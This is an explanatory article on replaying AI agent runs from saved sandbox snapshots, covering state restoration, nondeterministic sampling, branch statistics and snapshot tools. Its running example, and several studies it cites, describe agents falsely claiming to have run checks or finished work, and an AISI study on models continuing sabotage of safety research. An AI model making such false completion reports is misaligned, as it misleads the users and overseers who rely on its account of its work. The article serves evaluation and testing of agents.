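# Replaying AI Agent Runs from a Saved State: Environment Snapshots and Nondeterministic Inference

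## What it takes to return to the middle of an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases and calls websites, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Replaying an agent's run from a saved state means rebuilding the situation partway through the run and letting the agent continue from there, once or many times. Programmers have long done something similar with ordinary software, and researchers with game-playing programs. Agents are harder to replay because part of the situation lies in systems the tester does not control, and because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

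### The agent loop and a false report

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, sends it a context (the instructions, the task, tool descriptions and the history so far), reads the reply, carries out any tool call, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back. One pass around this loop is a step. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) write the loop as a chain from state to model output to action to observation to the next state. In their formula, the observation depends on both the action and the environment, so the same command can return a different result an hour later.

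An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its model outputs, tool calls and results. It may not match the actual state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The agent succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation.

An agent might take 200 steps to migrate a shop's order database to a new system. It logs in with a token, a temporary credential issued at the start, and looks up payments through a live outside service that the tester can't save or restore. At step 180, the agent writes in a progress report that it compared every migrated order with the payment records and found no mismatch, but the trajectory contains no such comparison. The last 20 steps run without errors, and the shop's owner might delete the old database because of that claim.

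Failures like this do happen. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that run into an obstacle and then claim to have performed operations they never performed. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents, and found that both the builders and the agents they built made claims of completion that the record contradicted. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that coding agents declared their work verified, with no relevant test after their last change to the code, in 22 of 510 runs under one setup and 32 of 510 under another, or about 4 and 6 percent. These figures are rough because an AI assistant, not independent human reviewers, classified the runs.

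### Why go back to step 180

A trajectory alone shows a tester what happened but not how likely it was. Suppose the agent, put back in exactly the same position, makes the false claim one time in twenty. A hundred continuations would show the claim about five times, and even five in a hundred is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2 to 11 percent. Running the whole migration afresh a hundred times would take 18,000 steps just to reach step 180 in each run. Those runs would also reach that step with different histories, so they would measure how often the agent makes such claims in migrations generally, not how often it does so from this position. Long runs can also use many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran its simulated network attacks with a budget of 100 million tokens.

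The alternative is to save a copy of the environment's state at one moment, called a snapshot, during the original uninterrupted run (the live run). The tester can then restore the snapshot, meaning rebuild the environment from it, as often as needed. Each new continuation from the snapshot is called a branch.

Branches also allow experiments. If the tester suspects that the agent skipped the comparison because of an error message at step 150, she can remove the message from the restored context, run another hundred branches and compare the two rates. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used restarts to find where coding agents went wrong in failed runs. It defines V(t) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history up to step t with the steps left in its budget. The drop V(t−1) − V(t) is how much step t reduced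 that probability. Runs averaged 61 steps, and tracing V through one failed run took 331 continuations on average.

That is a lot of work, and reading the trajectory would be easier. Shen and colleagues tested this too, by asking four strong language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. At 64 of the 95 marked steps they measured, the agent's estimated chance of success did not fall. Some estimates used as few as 16 continuations on either side of a step, which could easily miss a small fall, but only four of the 95 steps showed a fall of 0.2 or more. For the migration, the tester would measure the probability that the agent makes the false report, instead of the probability that it succeeds, and look for the step where it jumps.

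Safety testers sometimes have a model continue from a history it did not produce. In AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), a separate model generated research sessions that contained sabotage. The testers cut these sessions off at various points and had the tested model take over, to see whether it would correct the sabotage or continue it. AISI treats the results as less direct evidence than those from a search for unprompted sabotage, since a model may never encounter such a history in actual use.

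### What the state consists of

Returning to step 180 means rebuilding everything that could affect what happens next, as it stood when the harness sent the request that produced the false report. That covers the text the model sees, the files, the running processes and their memory, the clock and random number streams, the outside services, and the server that runs the model.

If the tester restores the machine but starts the agent with an empty context, the agent finds a nearly finished migration and no record of how it came about. It may well run the missing comparison, which would make the failure disappear without explaining it. It may also spend a long time working out what has already been done. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) restored sandboxes for new agents in this way. One of those agents used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful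 attempt from scratch needed about 90,000 over 11.

Leaving too much text in the context also causes problems. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and rolling back agents' environments, leaves the context unchanged on a rollback so that the agent keeps what it learned from failed attempts. This makes sense for an agent recovering from an error, but a tester who did the same would return the environment to step 180 while leaving steps 181 to 200 in the agent's context. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method that branches agent runs, avoids this mismatch by allowing branches only where the context and the environment describe the same point of the attempt.

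Cutting the context back to an earlier point leaves the files unchanged. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of commands that delete files or install packages, whose effects stay on the disk whatever happens to the prompt. In the migration, the context would show orders still to be moved while the disk held the finished database. Saving only the program code is not enough either. Graviet and Shah built a repair task in which the progress was stored in a database file outside the code repository. Agents solved it in four of five attempts when they started from a full snapshot, but in none of five when they started from the saved code changes.

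Some state never reaches the disk. Near step 180, the database server may be holding a half-finished transaction in memory, and a copying job may be running in the background. If the tester restores only the files, the job is gone, the server is down, and the agent's next query fails, so the branch shows how the agent repairs a server. Dong and colleagues describe two forms of this mismatch. If the files are restored while a process keeps running, the process holds contents that no longer exist on disk. A process restored without its matching files works on data that has since changed. SPROUT avoids the problem by forbidding background processes, so everything that persists between turns is on disk. An agent that keeps its own database server running during a migration could not follow that rule.

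The clock matters to the migration because the login token expires. If the token lasts a day and the tester restores Monday's snapshot on Friday, the payment service rejects the token, and the branch ends up testing how the agent handles a failed login. Random numbers are easier to overlook. Programs usually draw them from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose internal state determines every later draw. If a migration script picks 50 orders at random to inspect, a branch restored without the generator's state inspects a different 50. For its Atari experiments, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a method for training game-playing and control programs, saves the step counters and the generator that decides when the emulator repeats the player's last move. A restored branch then resumes the same stream of chance events with new moves from the player.

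*Safe to Resume?* (2026) puts payment systems, mailboxes and remote databases in an "outside world" that restoring an agent does not generally restore. Suppose the agent issued a test refund at step 190 of the live run. If a new branch starts from step 180, the payment system still shows that refund, but nothing in the agent's context explains it. Ten steps later, the agent may issue a second refund, with real money. Disconnecting the payment system prevents this, but an agent that cannot look up payments is in a different situation from one that could have but didn't.

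A tester without a snapshot might rebuild the environment by rerunning the recorded commands from the beginning. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses snapshots for the puzzle games Minesweeper and Sokoban, and repeats the recorded actions in two text-based simulators without a general snapshot function. Rerunning commands works only if the environment responds the same way each time and the tester can reset anything outside it. Shen and colleagues rebuilt their coding runs this way, without network access, and compared each new output with the recorded one. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that changed between executions. The method is even worse for the migration because repeating 179 steps also repeats every call to the payment service.

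### The model server, tokens and temperature

Even if everything else is restored perfectly and the request at step 180 is identical to the original, the model's reply can differ, and the agent might run the comparison this time.

The reason begins with how a model produces text. It writes one token at a time (these tokens have nothing to do with the login token). For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

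pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 87 percent at T = 0.5, 64 percent at T = 1 and 45 percent at T = 2. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as a special case and picks the token with the highest score. This method is called greedy decoding and involves no random draw.

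Greedy decoding gives the same text every time if the token scores don't change. Hydari and Iqbal note that the scores may change if the server processes the request alongside different ones, rounds its arithmetic differently or runs another version of the model. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and one early token may determine whether a reply contains a tool call or a claim that the call has already happened.

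### Two older ideas

Debuggers that record and replay programs let testers see the same failure again. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a well-known example that began at Mozilla. Because processors are mostly deterministic, rr records only a program's inputs and whatever else can vary between runs, mainly the operating system's responses to the program's requests and the timing of interruptions. On replay, the program computes everything again, but rr supplies the recorded results instead of reopening files or redoing the original operations. For programs that do little in parallel, both recording and replay take less than twice the normal time. The first version required Intel processors, but rr now also supports certain AMD and ARM chips.

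For the migration, the boundary would run around the harness, and the recording would hold the model's replies and the results of every tool call. The tester could then replay step 180 as often as she liked without touching the payment service. She could not find out what else the agent might have done there, because the recording contains only one reply for that step. O'Callahan and colleagues also report that a small error in the replayed state may cause no visible difference until long after it occurs, so they built many internal checks into rr. Anyone replaying a long run should expect the same problem.

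Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for games in which rewards are rare, returns to an earlier state to try something different from there. Earlier learning programs made random moves throughout the game, so they tended to fail to get back to a promising position before they could explore from it, a problem that *Go-Explore* (2019) calls derailment. Go-Explore algorithms keep an archive of visited states, return to one without exploring on the way, and only then try new moves. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues did this by restoring the game emulator's saved state. After further training, their programs scored about four times the previous best in *Montezuma's Revenge* and beat the average human in *Pitfall*, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same test conditions. The further training was necessary because a sequence of moves found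 by restoring states could fail if the game behaved slightly differently.

An Atari emulator holds the game's entire state, including its random numbers, and a program can save that state almost instantly. The shop's migration has no single place that holds all its state. How much the missing state matters depends on whether the tester wants to repeat the same execution, as rr does, or start a new one from the same point, as Go-Explore does.

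## Choosing between exact replay and fresh continuations

Repeating step 180 of the migration exactly requires the same model replies as before, while sampling what else might have happened there requires replies that vary as they would in ordinary use. The tester therefore has to decide what the test should establish before she picks a random seed or changes the model server.

### Three properties of a replay

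In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) divide the situation at a given step into three parts that are easy to confuse: the environment's state, the state of the running processes (including their random number streams), and the history that the agent sees.

- Restoration: the branch starts from the same environment and process state as the live run. The tester has to measure this, by checking how often restored runs agree with a reference run, against a threshold she fixed beforehand.
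- Exact replay: a deterministic agent that meets the same chance events produces continuations that match bit for bit.
- Equality in distribution: with independent randomness, individual continuations differ, but each outcome is as likely in a branch as it was in the live run from that point.

To debug one incident, the tester needs exact replay. She wants to reproduce the false report with the same context and the same processes running, and perhaps test whether a new check in the harness would have caught it. Fresh continuations are a poor way to do this because, if the agent makes the false report once in a hundred times from this state, nearly all of them will not contain it.

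Estimating a failure rate requires restoring the saved state and sampling fresh continuations from the same distribution as the original run. Exact replay doesn't help because a hundred exact replays provide only one independent observation.

Comparing two versions of an agent's history can require fresh continuations or exact replay, depending on the claim. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to edit what the agent sees while holding the rest of the state fixed: repair its earlier errors, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert an error that never happened. To show that the error message at step 150 makes false reports more common, the tester needs many fresh continuations from the history with the message and from the history without it. To show that this particular run would have ended honestly without the message, she also needs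 exact replay, because otherwise a different ending might be due to chance.

If the error behind the message also damaged a table, editing only the history creates a branch with a clean history and a damaged database, which no actual run would produce. That branch measures only the effect of reading the message. To measure the full effect of the error, the tester has to branch before step 150 and prevent the error, or change both the history and the database.

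### Why varying replies need not spoil a failure rate

Let Y be 1 if a continuation from step 180 contains the false report and 0 if it doesn't. Its value depends on four things:

Y = f(x, h, U, B)

Here x is the restored state and h is the history. U represents the random draws that the sampler and the tools make, and B represents everything that varies inside the model server, such as which other requests it processes at the same time.

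Exact replay requires the same U and the same B at every model call. Hydari and Iqbal note that a single sampled step repeats only if the model weights, context, decoding procedure, random generator state and numerical environment all match. A seed fixes U at best. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, and none of four comparable calls reproduced its earlier reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. Four calls is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but a tester using that service still cannot replay a run exactly.

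The failure rate from this position is the average of Y over U and B:

p = E[f(x, h, U, B)]

Each fresh continuation has a new U and a new B. If both come from the same distributions as in the live run, each branch has probability p of containing the false report, and the expected share of branches that contain it is also p. The tester can't repeat any one branch, but she doesn't need to, because the p she wants to know already includes the effect of variation in the server.

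Rates measured from fresh continuations are less sensitive to rounding differences when the agent samples its tokens than when it runs at temperature zero. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model completing a list of ingredients, with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. If a rounding difference swaps the two figures, greedy decoding changes from always writing "eggs" to always writing "butter", while a sampler at temperature one writes "eggs" 49.9 percent of the time instead of 50. Sampling doesn't guarantee a stable rate, because small shifts can add up over a long branch. But at temperature zero, the model's replies vary only because of server noise, so the measured rate may depend heavily on how busy the server was.

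### When the estimate goes wrong

The argument holds only if the restored state is complete. If the restore loses the background copying job, the agent may spend its remaining steps on repairs and never write a progress report, which would drop the measured rate to zero. Running a thousand more branches would only make the wrong rate look more precise. Comparing the branches with each other doesn't expose the problem either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical copies that matched each other but not the live run, because the snapshot lacked the position of a random stream. The restore never includes the payment service's state, so the measured rate applies to a migration run against today's payment records.

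The model and the way it runs also have to stay the same. If the provider replaces the model behind the same name after the live run, later branches measure a different agent. Changing the temperature has the same effect, and moving to a server that stores the weights at lower precision may too. A tester who sends a hundred identical requests at once at night can affect the results, because the server may batch them in ways it never would during a working day.

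Finally, the branches should be sampled independently. On a repeatable server, a hundred branches with the same seed will all produce the same run. A cache that returns stored replies to identical requests has the same effect. Branches can also affect each other through the payment service, for example if the first forty use up its request limit and the rest receive errors.

Partial sharing is harder to notice. If the tester restores the migration script's random generator, as she should for exact replay, every branch inspects the same 50 orders. If those orders happen to contain an obvious mismatch, that may prompt the agent to run the full comparison in every branch. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied this kind of dependence with agents in a simulated back office whose tools fail at random. Write λ for the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from the shared chance events.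 For estimating an average, n runs that share those events are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

independent runs. With λ at 0.2, a hundred branches are worth about five. To estimate a rate, the tester should therefore give each branch new seeds for the tools as well as for the model.

### How many branches

If each branch independently shows the failure with probability p, all n branches miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

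n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For a failure rate of 20 percent, that is 14 branches. It takes 59 for a rate of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. For small p, the answer is close to 3/p.

The same formula can also put an upper limit on the failure rate when no failure appears. If 299 branches from step 180 contain no false report, the tester can rule out a rate of 1 percent or more from that position, at 95 percent confidence, but she can't conclude that the rate is zero. Measuring how common a failure is takes many more branches than seeing it once. Estimating a rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point either way takes roughly 1,800 branches.

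### Starting from a run that failed

The tester chose step 180 of this run because the agent made a false report there. The step is therefore useful for studying that report, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often migrations go wrong.

Suppose 5 percent of migrations hit a confusing error, and from step 180 of those runs the agent makes the false report 60 percent of the time. In the other 95 percent of migrations, the rate from step 180 is 1 percent. The rate over all migrations is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4 percent. But about three quarters of the failed runs hit the confusing error, so a tester who picks failed runs and branches from them at step 180 will measure an average rate of 46 percent. That is more than ten times the true rate, even if every restore is perfect.

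The same thing happens whenever positions differ in how risky they are. If r is the failure rate from a position, the positions a tester finds by picking failed runs at random have an average rate of E[r²]/E[r], which is larger than E[r] unless every position has the same rate. Running more branches from the same snapshot doesn't correct this. To estimate the overall rate, she has to choose runs without looking at how they ended, for example by saving a snapshot at step 180 of fifty ordinary migrations and continuing each a few times. She should also leave the original failure out of the count for its position, because it is the reason she chose that snapshot.

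### Comparing two histories with the same luck

When the tester compares M branches that include the error message with M that don't, much of the uncertainty in the difference comes from luck: one version may happen to meet more tool failures, or draw more unlikely tokens. She can reduce it by running the branches in pairs and giving both members of a pair the same random numbers. Simulation researchers know this technique as common random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the estimated difference between outcomes Y₁ and Y₀ over M pairs:

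Var = (1/M) × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)]

The covariance is zero when the branches are independent. If shared randomness tends to push both versions towards the same outcome, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference between their outcomes falls.

Suppose the agent makes the false report 5 percent of the time with the message and 2 percent without it. For independent branches, the variance of the difference per pair is 0.0475 + 0.0196 = 0.0671. In the best case for pairing, every random draw that produces a false report without the message also produces one with it. The two outcomes then differ in only 3 percent of pairs, and the variance falls to 0.0291. The tester needs about 290 pairs instead of 670 for a standard error of one percentage point. Sharma (2025) notes in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that the paired design performs just like independent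 runs if the random draws affect the two versions in unrelated ways.

Starting both branches with the same seed is often not enough to give matching events the same random numbers. An ordinary random generator produces numbers in sequence, so if one branch makes an extra draw, every later event gets a different number. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. Checking whether it works uses one extra random number per recipient, which shifts all later draws and changes the course of the epidemic. They instead compute each number from the seed and a name for the event. For the migration, the name might be "second attempt to look up order 4127". Sakib builds such names from the tool, the resource and the number of earlier attempts, and leaves out free text so that an agent can't change the random outcome by rewording a request.

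The model's own tokens need a similar treatment, and the Gumbel-max method provides one. For each token i in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), where uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ/T + gᵢ

where zᵢ is the token's score and T the temperature. This selects each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. The difference is that all the randomness now sits in the numbers gᵢ, apart from the scores. As *Gumbel Machine* (2026) points out, a program can store these numbers and reuse them to replay the draw. If nobody stored them, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise behind an existing text, so that a tester can generate what the model might have written after a change, with that noise held fixed.

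Sharing the gᵢ makes two branches pick the same token where their probabilities are similar. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. Suppose the sampler picks A. If a change then raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the same noise must pick A again, because A already scored higher than B with the noise added, and the change widens that gap.

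Other ways of sharing randomness are less stable than Gumbel-max. One common method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token at a random point, so a small change to one token's probability moves the boundaries of those after it. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) compared the two methods when a sampling server and a training server computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. The comparison included only positions where the model was less than 99 percent sure of the next token. In the setting with the smallest differences, the servers picked different tokens 0.85 percent of the time with Gumbel-max and 2.18 percent with the line method.

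Even a 0.85 percent disagreement rate is too high for exact replay. If disagreements were independent, two branches would have about an 82 percent chance of diverging within the first 200 such positions. After diverging, they still share noise at each position, but the surrounding text is different. Alignment can also fail because of implementation details. Fanucci and El Hassani's first version counted calls to the sampler, and the count reset whenever the server interrupted a request, so they switched to numbering positions within each request.

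How much a tester gains depends on how similar the two sets of probabilities are. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared different models using shared Gumbel noise. For two Llama models with one and three billion parameters, answering computer science questions with a single letter, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed for the same accuracy by 40 percent. The reduction reached 75 percent for closely related models, but there was none for very different ones. One model given two nearly identical histories should produce similar probabilities at first. But the texts have many more chances to diverge over a 20-step branch than in a one-letter answer, so the tester should estimate the covariance from a small pilot before counting on a reduction. She also needs the model's token probabilities,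 which a hosted service may not provide. If it doesn't, she can still share the tools' random numbers.

Besides affecting precision, pairing changes the share of pairs in which only the version with the message fails. In the migration example, that share is 4.9 percent with independent branches and 3 percent with the best possible pairing. Pairing does not change either version's failure rate or the difference between the two rates, so the tester should report that difference. She should also draw new noise for every pair, since reusing one set throughout would bring back the loss that Sakib's formula describes.

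### The case against deterministic testing

Joshi and colleagues object to using deterministic inference by default when evaluating language models. They argue that a model defines a probability distribution over replies, so testing only one greedy reply per prompt hides both what the model can do and how it can fail.

One experiment used reworded test items from four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The rewording didn't change the correct answers. For GPT-4o, the ratio of accuracy on the reworded items to accuracy on the originals was between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding, and between 0.87 and 0.93 with a majority vote over ten samples. Most of the 17 models showed the same pattern, with a few exceptions on the sentiment task. However, only the sampling condition had ten attempts and a vote, so the comparison can't separate the benefit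 of random sampling from the benefit of voting.

The same problem affects their results on arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled attempts was correct, and reported gains of 8 to 15 percentage points over a single greedy attempt for three models. They also describe these values as simulated, so the gains are more an illustration than a measurement.

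Their safety argument is stronger. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability q, at least one of k samples is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 1 percent and k = 16, that is about 15 percent, but a greedy test detects no risk if the most probable reply is safe. In one case they describe, the greedy reply was safe and 3 of 16 samples were harmful. In their summary of seven models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill fails on 3 percent of attack prompts with greedy decoding and on 28 percent with eight samples. Those figures also come from simulations, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It uses the same calculation as the number of branches above. In the migration, if the shop runs its agent at temperature one and the false report has a 5 percent chance, a greedy branch from step 180 will probably contain no false report, however often the tester repeats it.

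Exact replay is still useful for debugging. Joshi and colleagues call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing (checking that a change has not broken something that worked), and they accept that forensic analysis can require an exact replay of past behaviour. Their experiments test greedy decoding, but sampling can also be deterministic. A server with repeatable arithmetic can sample at temperature one and still give the same reply whenever it receives the same seed. The tester can then run 299 branches with 299 different seeds to look for the false report. If it appears in branch 212, she can rerun that branch by restoring the environment and its random streams and using the same seed. On a hosted model that ignores seeds, she can still run the 299 branches, but she has to save every reply as it arrives because she may never get the same one again.

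## Saving the sandbox: files, processes and memory

One exact replay and 299 fresh continuations all start from the same copy of the migration's sandbox, saved at step 180. At that step, the sandbox holds scripts in a code repository, database files in a separate directory, and installed packages. A database server is running with a half-finished transaction in memory, and a background job is copying orders. Each way of saving the sandbox keeps only part of this state.

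### What each level keeps

The harness already has the text of the conversation, so saving it takes almost no extra work. Some coding tools also save the agent's file edits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with checkpoints, but Anthropic notes that they don't track files that shell commands modify. The migration agent does most of its work through shell commands, so such a checkpoint would not save the database.

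Git, the usual version-control program for code, can store the difference between the current files and an earlier version. This would save the migration scripts but not the packages or the database, which are outside the repository. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *TimeTravelContainer* that a separate Git working copy for each branch duplicates every file, even those the branch doesn't change, and that Git suits text better than large binary files. According to Dong and colleagues, two widely used coding harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the repository with Git and so lose the state of running processes, such as a debugging history.

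A snapshot of the whole filesystem keeps the packages and the database files as well. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, offers this as an option. According to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, a sandbox restored this way reboots from disk, which takes several seconds, and every service inside has to restart. In the migration, the database server would use its log to undo the unfinished transaction, as it would after a power cut, and the copying job would be gone.

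A snapshot of the "whole filesystem" can also leave files out. Docker, a common program for running containers, has a commit command that saves a container's file changes but excludes mounted volumes, which are storage areas attached from outside the container. People often keep a database's files in a mounted volume, so a tester who relied on the command could get a snapshot that contains every package but is missing the orders stored in the database.

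To keep the copying job, the tester has to save running processes. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that writes a group of processes to disk, including their memory, threads, process numbers and lists of open files. It doesn't save the files themselves, and CRIU's *Filesystem C/R* states that the filesystem must be the same on restore. The saved data contains paths to the container's modified files, so CRIU's *FAQ* tells Docker users to also commit the container to an image and to restore only onto that image.

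Some processes can't be saved this way. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists programs that use most kinds of hardware device and programs running under a debugger. CRIU needs special options to save file locks and connections to anything outside the saved group. The migration may well have both, since database servers often lock their files and the agent's scripts talk to the payment service. Guo and colleagues point out that restoring also requires elevated privileges, which users of shared computers often lack.

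A tester who saves the whole virtual machine doesn't have to decide which processes matter. Many agent sandboxes use Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines called microVMs. To take a snapshot, the tester pauses the machine, and Firecracker saves all of the machine's memory and the state of its emulated hardware. The snapshot doesn't include the disk, so the tester has to copy the disk files separately before resuming the machine.

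Services built on Firecracker also save the disk. AWS's *Working with snapshots* lists the memory of all processes, the root filesystem, and open files and connections among what its snapshots capture. E2B saves files and memory by default, and its users can start many sandboxes from one snapshot while the original keeps running. E2B suggests taking a snapshot before "applying a migration". Only its filesystem-only option leaves out process memory, although Guo and colleagues describe E2B's snapshots in general as doing so.

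Taking a snapshot can disturb the live run. E2B briefly pauses the sandbox and drops every open connection to it, including the one that carries a command's output. If the harness takes the snapshot in the middle of a command and doesn't reconnect properly, the agent may see an error caused by the snapshot. Taking snapshots between steps is safer.

### Files and memory from the same moment

A snapshot that contains both files and memory can still be wrong if the two don't match.

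After a rollback, a running process's memory can be newer than the files. A database server, for example, keeps recently used parts of its tables in memory. If the tester rolls the files back to step 180 but leaves the server running in its step 200 state, the server may answer queries with orders that are no longer on disk. It may also later write its newer data over parts of the older files.

Memory can also be older than the files. An operating system keeps a record in memory of which parts of the disk are in use. If the tester restores the memory from step 180 and keeps the disk from step 200, the system may write new data over blocks that its old record still marks as free. Virtuozzo's *Snapshot XML format*, part of the documentation for a virtual machine manager, says that restoring memory after the disks have changed is likely to corrupt data.

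Both mismatches can arise when the tester takes the snapshot, even if she later restores every part of it. Suppose the copying job exports orders in batches of 100, writes each batch to its own file and keeps only the last batch's number in memory. The tester saves the disk after the job has written batch 410, then saves the memory a second later, after batch 412. Every branch continues with batch 413, and the 200 orders in batches 411 and 412 are missing. If she saves the memory first, the job exports those two batches again, which is harmless if it overwrites the same files but produces 200 duplicate orders if it creates new ones.

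This would affect the behaviour under test. An agent that honestly ran the comparison in one of these branches would find missing orders, although none were missing in the live run. Nothing in the branch would show that the snapshot had caused the discrepancy.

To avoid this, nothing may change between saving the files and saving the memory. *Planarian* describes one way to do it. The system waits for tool calls in progress to finish, blocks new ones and freezes every process in the container. It saves the processes with CRIU and the files with a filesystem snapshot, then unfreezes the container. It treats the snapshot as valid only if every part succeeded. To restore, it stops the container, puts the files back and then restarts the processes.

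Freezing matters even between steps. While the agent waits for the model's next reply, the background job keeps copying orders.

### Copy-on-write and forking

A hundred complete copies of a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory would take 800 gigabytes, most of it duplicated. Snapshot systems avoid this with copy-on-write, in which all branches share one original and the system copies a piece only when a branch first changes it. If each branch changes one gigabyte, the total falls to about 108 gigabytes.

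When Firecracker loads a snapshot, it reads each page of memory (usually 4 kilobytes) from the saved file only when the guest needs it, and it writes any changes to a private copy. The saved file has to remain in place and unmodified while a branch is using it.

Files are usually saved as a stack of layers. The lower layers are read-only, and the top one records all changes. To save the current state, the system freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To return to an earlier state, it selects the layers that belonged to that state and adds an empty top layer. Neither operation takes longer when the layers hold more data.

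Databases are difficult to save in layers because they keep many records in one file. Linux's standard layered filesystem, OverlayFS, copies a whole file into the top layer when a program first changes any part of it. If the orders sit in a 20-gigabyte file, changing one order after a snapshot could copy all 20 gigabytes. Dong and colleagues avoid this by putting the layers on a disk format that can share parts of files, so the system duplicates only the 4-kilobyte blocks that a program overwrites. In their tests, the amount written for a small change stayed flat as the file grew, but the largest file was one megabyte, far smaller than a typical order database.

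Linux can also copy a running process this way. Its fork operation creates a second process that shares the first one's memory until either of them writes to it. If the system freezes the second process immediately, that process becomes an in-memory snapshot that the system can fork again for every new branch.

However, fork copies only the thread that calls it. If another thread held a lock at that moment, the copy contains a lock that no thread will release, and the program may hang. Guo and colleagues add that the copy doesn't preserve process numbers or the relationships between processes. A database server made up of several cooperating processes would probably not work after being copied this way.

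Their own system, TimeTravelContainer, works around this by running the sandbox on an ordinary program that substitutes for the Linux kernel. This program tracks all processes, files and internal connections, so it can copy them together without elevated privileges. Guo and colleagues tested it on chip-design software that occupies many gigabytes of memory. Copying a running session of one program took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving its state to files and loading it again.

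### How DeltaBox saves and restores

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox, which combines file layers with frozen processes, after observing that little changes between steps. In tree searches over coding problems, an average step changed 12.2 percent of the process memory and about 0.005 percent of the filesystem. A migration that copies thousands of orders in one step would change a larger share of the disk.

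The agent's worker, the process that carries out its actions, runs inside the sandbox. DeltaBox saves its state as follows:

1. The worker finishes its action and reaches a point where it has one thread and no half-written files. The request for the model's next reply is already on its way through a separate process, which keeps the connection open.
2. The worker forks, and DeltaBox freezes the new copy.
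3. If any files have changed, DeltaBox freezes the top file layer and adds an empty one. The worker does nothing in the meantime, so the files match the frozen process.
4. In the background, CRIU writes the changed memory to disk, in case the frozen process is later lost.
5. DeltaBox adds the finished snapshot to its list. If something crashes before this step, the incomplete snapshot never becomes available for a restore.

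To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox kills the current worker and switches back to the snapshot's file layers. At the same time, it forks the frozen process to create a new worker. The new worker resumes at the instruction immediately after the save and waits for a command, which DeltaBox sends only when both the files and the process are ready.

Ordinary OverlayFS can't make that switch while programs have files open, because it fixes the stack of layers when the filesystem starts. So Dong and colleagues modified it to switch layers in 0.19 milliseconds on average. When a program next uses a file it already had open, the modified filesystem redirects the program to the right layer.

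The table shows mean times in milliseconds for DeltaBox and five other methods on tree searches over problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy the files and re-run the recorded actions | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker memory snapshots with separate disk snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with a copy of the files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox, another microVM system | 840 | 644 |
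| E2B on the researchers' own server | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save, but it does this while the agent is waiting for the model, so the agent isn't delayed. With E2B, the agent has to wait while the system pauses, saves and resumes the whole machine. The first method's save time covers only one copy of the original repository at the start of a run. Restoring with that method takes 14.2 seconds, mostly to restart the agent (45 percent) and repeat earlier actions (51 percent). The searches measured were at most 15 steps deep, so returning to step 180 could take much longer.

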